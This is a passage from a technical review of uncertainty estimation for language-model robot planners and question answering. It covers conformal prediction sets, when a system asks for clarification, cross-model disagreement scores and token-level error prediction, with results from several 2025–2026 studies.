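Several later methods look for the cause of the uncertainty before asking for help. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses one prompt to list every object and destination that fits an instruction, and another to get a plan with a stated confidence. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity in a command from uncertainty about parts of the room that the robot can't see. Other work changes how the conformal set is built. According to *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, one such method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities and outperforms methods that use them.

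Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes these outcomes in words and judges which of them satisfy the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal calibration then produces a set with three possible consequences:

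- If the set contains a single movement, the robot performs it.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above," the robot asks a person to guide its arm, and learns from the correction.

The vision-language model's raw probabilities were overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues have it list the possible intentions behind an instruction. It then evaluates the options separately for each intention and averages the results. Suppose the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" receives a probability of about 0.1 instead of almost zero.

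When a robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the steps with the method that asks the user questions, 10% when a person monitored the robot and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement in an ensemble of control networks triggered the intervention. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Ensemble disagreement does badly here because there are many successful ways to grasp a cup, so the networks can disagree about the movement without putting the task at risk. The comparison favors the method that asks questions because it counts each question as a single step of intervention.

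Clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but with 20 trials per condition, that is about three trials. The separation is also incomplete. A set containing one movement and "none of the above" has two options, so the robot asks what the user meant even if the doubt is whether the movement will work. A weak vision-language model can also produce large sets for clear instructions, as a weak planner can in KnowNo.

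Asking helps only if the answer is informative. *OntoPlan* (2026) used ten ambiguous tasks to test a planner that asks for clarification. The planner reached the goal in eight tasks when users answered its questions, but in only one when it received a fixed automatic reply. The test was small, but the questions were worth asking only because the users knew what they wanted.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

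A language model faces the same choice when it answers questions. If the question has several meanings, it should ask the user. If the model lacks the fact, the user probably lacks it too, and the model should look it up or abstain. Both problems can make repeated answers vary. In principle, the entropy identity can separate them, with interpretations of the question in place of model parameters:

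H(answer) = I(answer; interpretation) + E[H(answer | interpretation)]

Suppose a user asks what year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize. She won it for physics in 1903 and for chemistry in 1911. If a model assigns equal probability to the two interpretations and always gives the correct year once the prize is specified, it has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it in the first term. The user can remove it by naming the prize. If the user has already specified chemistry and the model gives 1911 and 1912 equal probability, the 1 bit is in the second term. A search would resolve it, but a clarifying question would not. Researchers often call ambiguity aleatoric because more training data would not remove it, but in this example it is easier to resolve than the uncertainty about the date. The calculation relies on the model to list the right interpretations, which it may fail to do on subjects its training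 data barely covers.

Confident errors are harder to catch, because resampling one model does not reveal a mistake that it always repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare a model's answers with those of other models. If s is the similarity in meaning between two answers, on a scale where 1 means identical, they define

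aleatoric = 1 − average s between the model's own answers

total = 1 − average s between its answers and the other models' answers

epistemic = total − aleatoric

A model that always gives the same wrong date has an aleatoric score of 0. If no other model gives that date, its epistemic score is close to 1. Unlike mutual information, the epistemic score can be negative. For example, if a model gives one answer 60% of the time and an unrelated answer 40% of the time, while the other models always give the first answer, its aleatoric score is 0.48 and its total is 0.40, so its epistemic score is −0.08.

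Hamidieh and colleagues used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right ones. For GPT-4o, an older commercial model, adding the epistemic score raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers to short factual questions from 0.59 to 0.70. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance.

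They also measured accuracy when the models abstained on the 20% of questions with the highest scores. These are the results for four of the ten datasets, averaged over the five smaller models:

| Dataset | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 59.5% | 53.2% | 60.2% |
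| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

The total score usually did best, as expected from Chow's rule, and the epistemic score alone was often worse than the aleatoric one. Cross-model disagreement therefore helps mainly by adding a part of the total that repeated sampling misses. It doesn't show whether to ask the user or look up the answer, because models can also disagree when they interpret an ambiguous question differently.

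The epistemic score worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as translation and factual questions. In summarization, many texts are acceptable, so models can disagree even when all of them are correct.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) look for errors while a model is still working toward an answer. At each token (a word or word fragment), they compute two aleatoric measures and an epistemic one, which estimates how much the predicted probability would change with small changes to the model's parameters. They then train a simple classifier on summaries of how each measure changes over the text to predict whether the final answer will be right. On grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC reached 0.807 with the full text and 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens, which is early enough to stop and try again. On logic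 puzzles, it ranged from near chance to 0.80. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply in correct solutions.

The epistemic features predicted errors slightly less well than the aleatoric ones. For deciding when to stop, separating the two again added little to a good estimate of the chance of error. The classifier also needs training solutions already marked right or wrong, and it doesn't indicate what kind of help would correct a mistake.

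Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all share. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models with similar training data can agree on a wrong answer, which would make cross-model disagreement too low. If all five models repeat the same false date, both scores are zero and the system answers confidently. Looking up the date would expose the error, but none of these scores would trigger a lookup.
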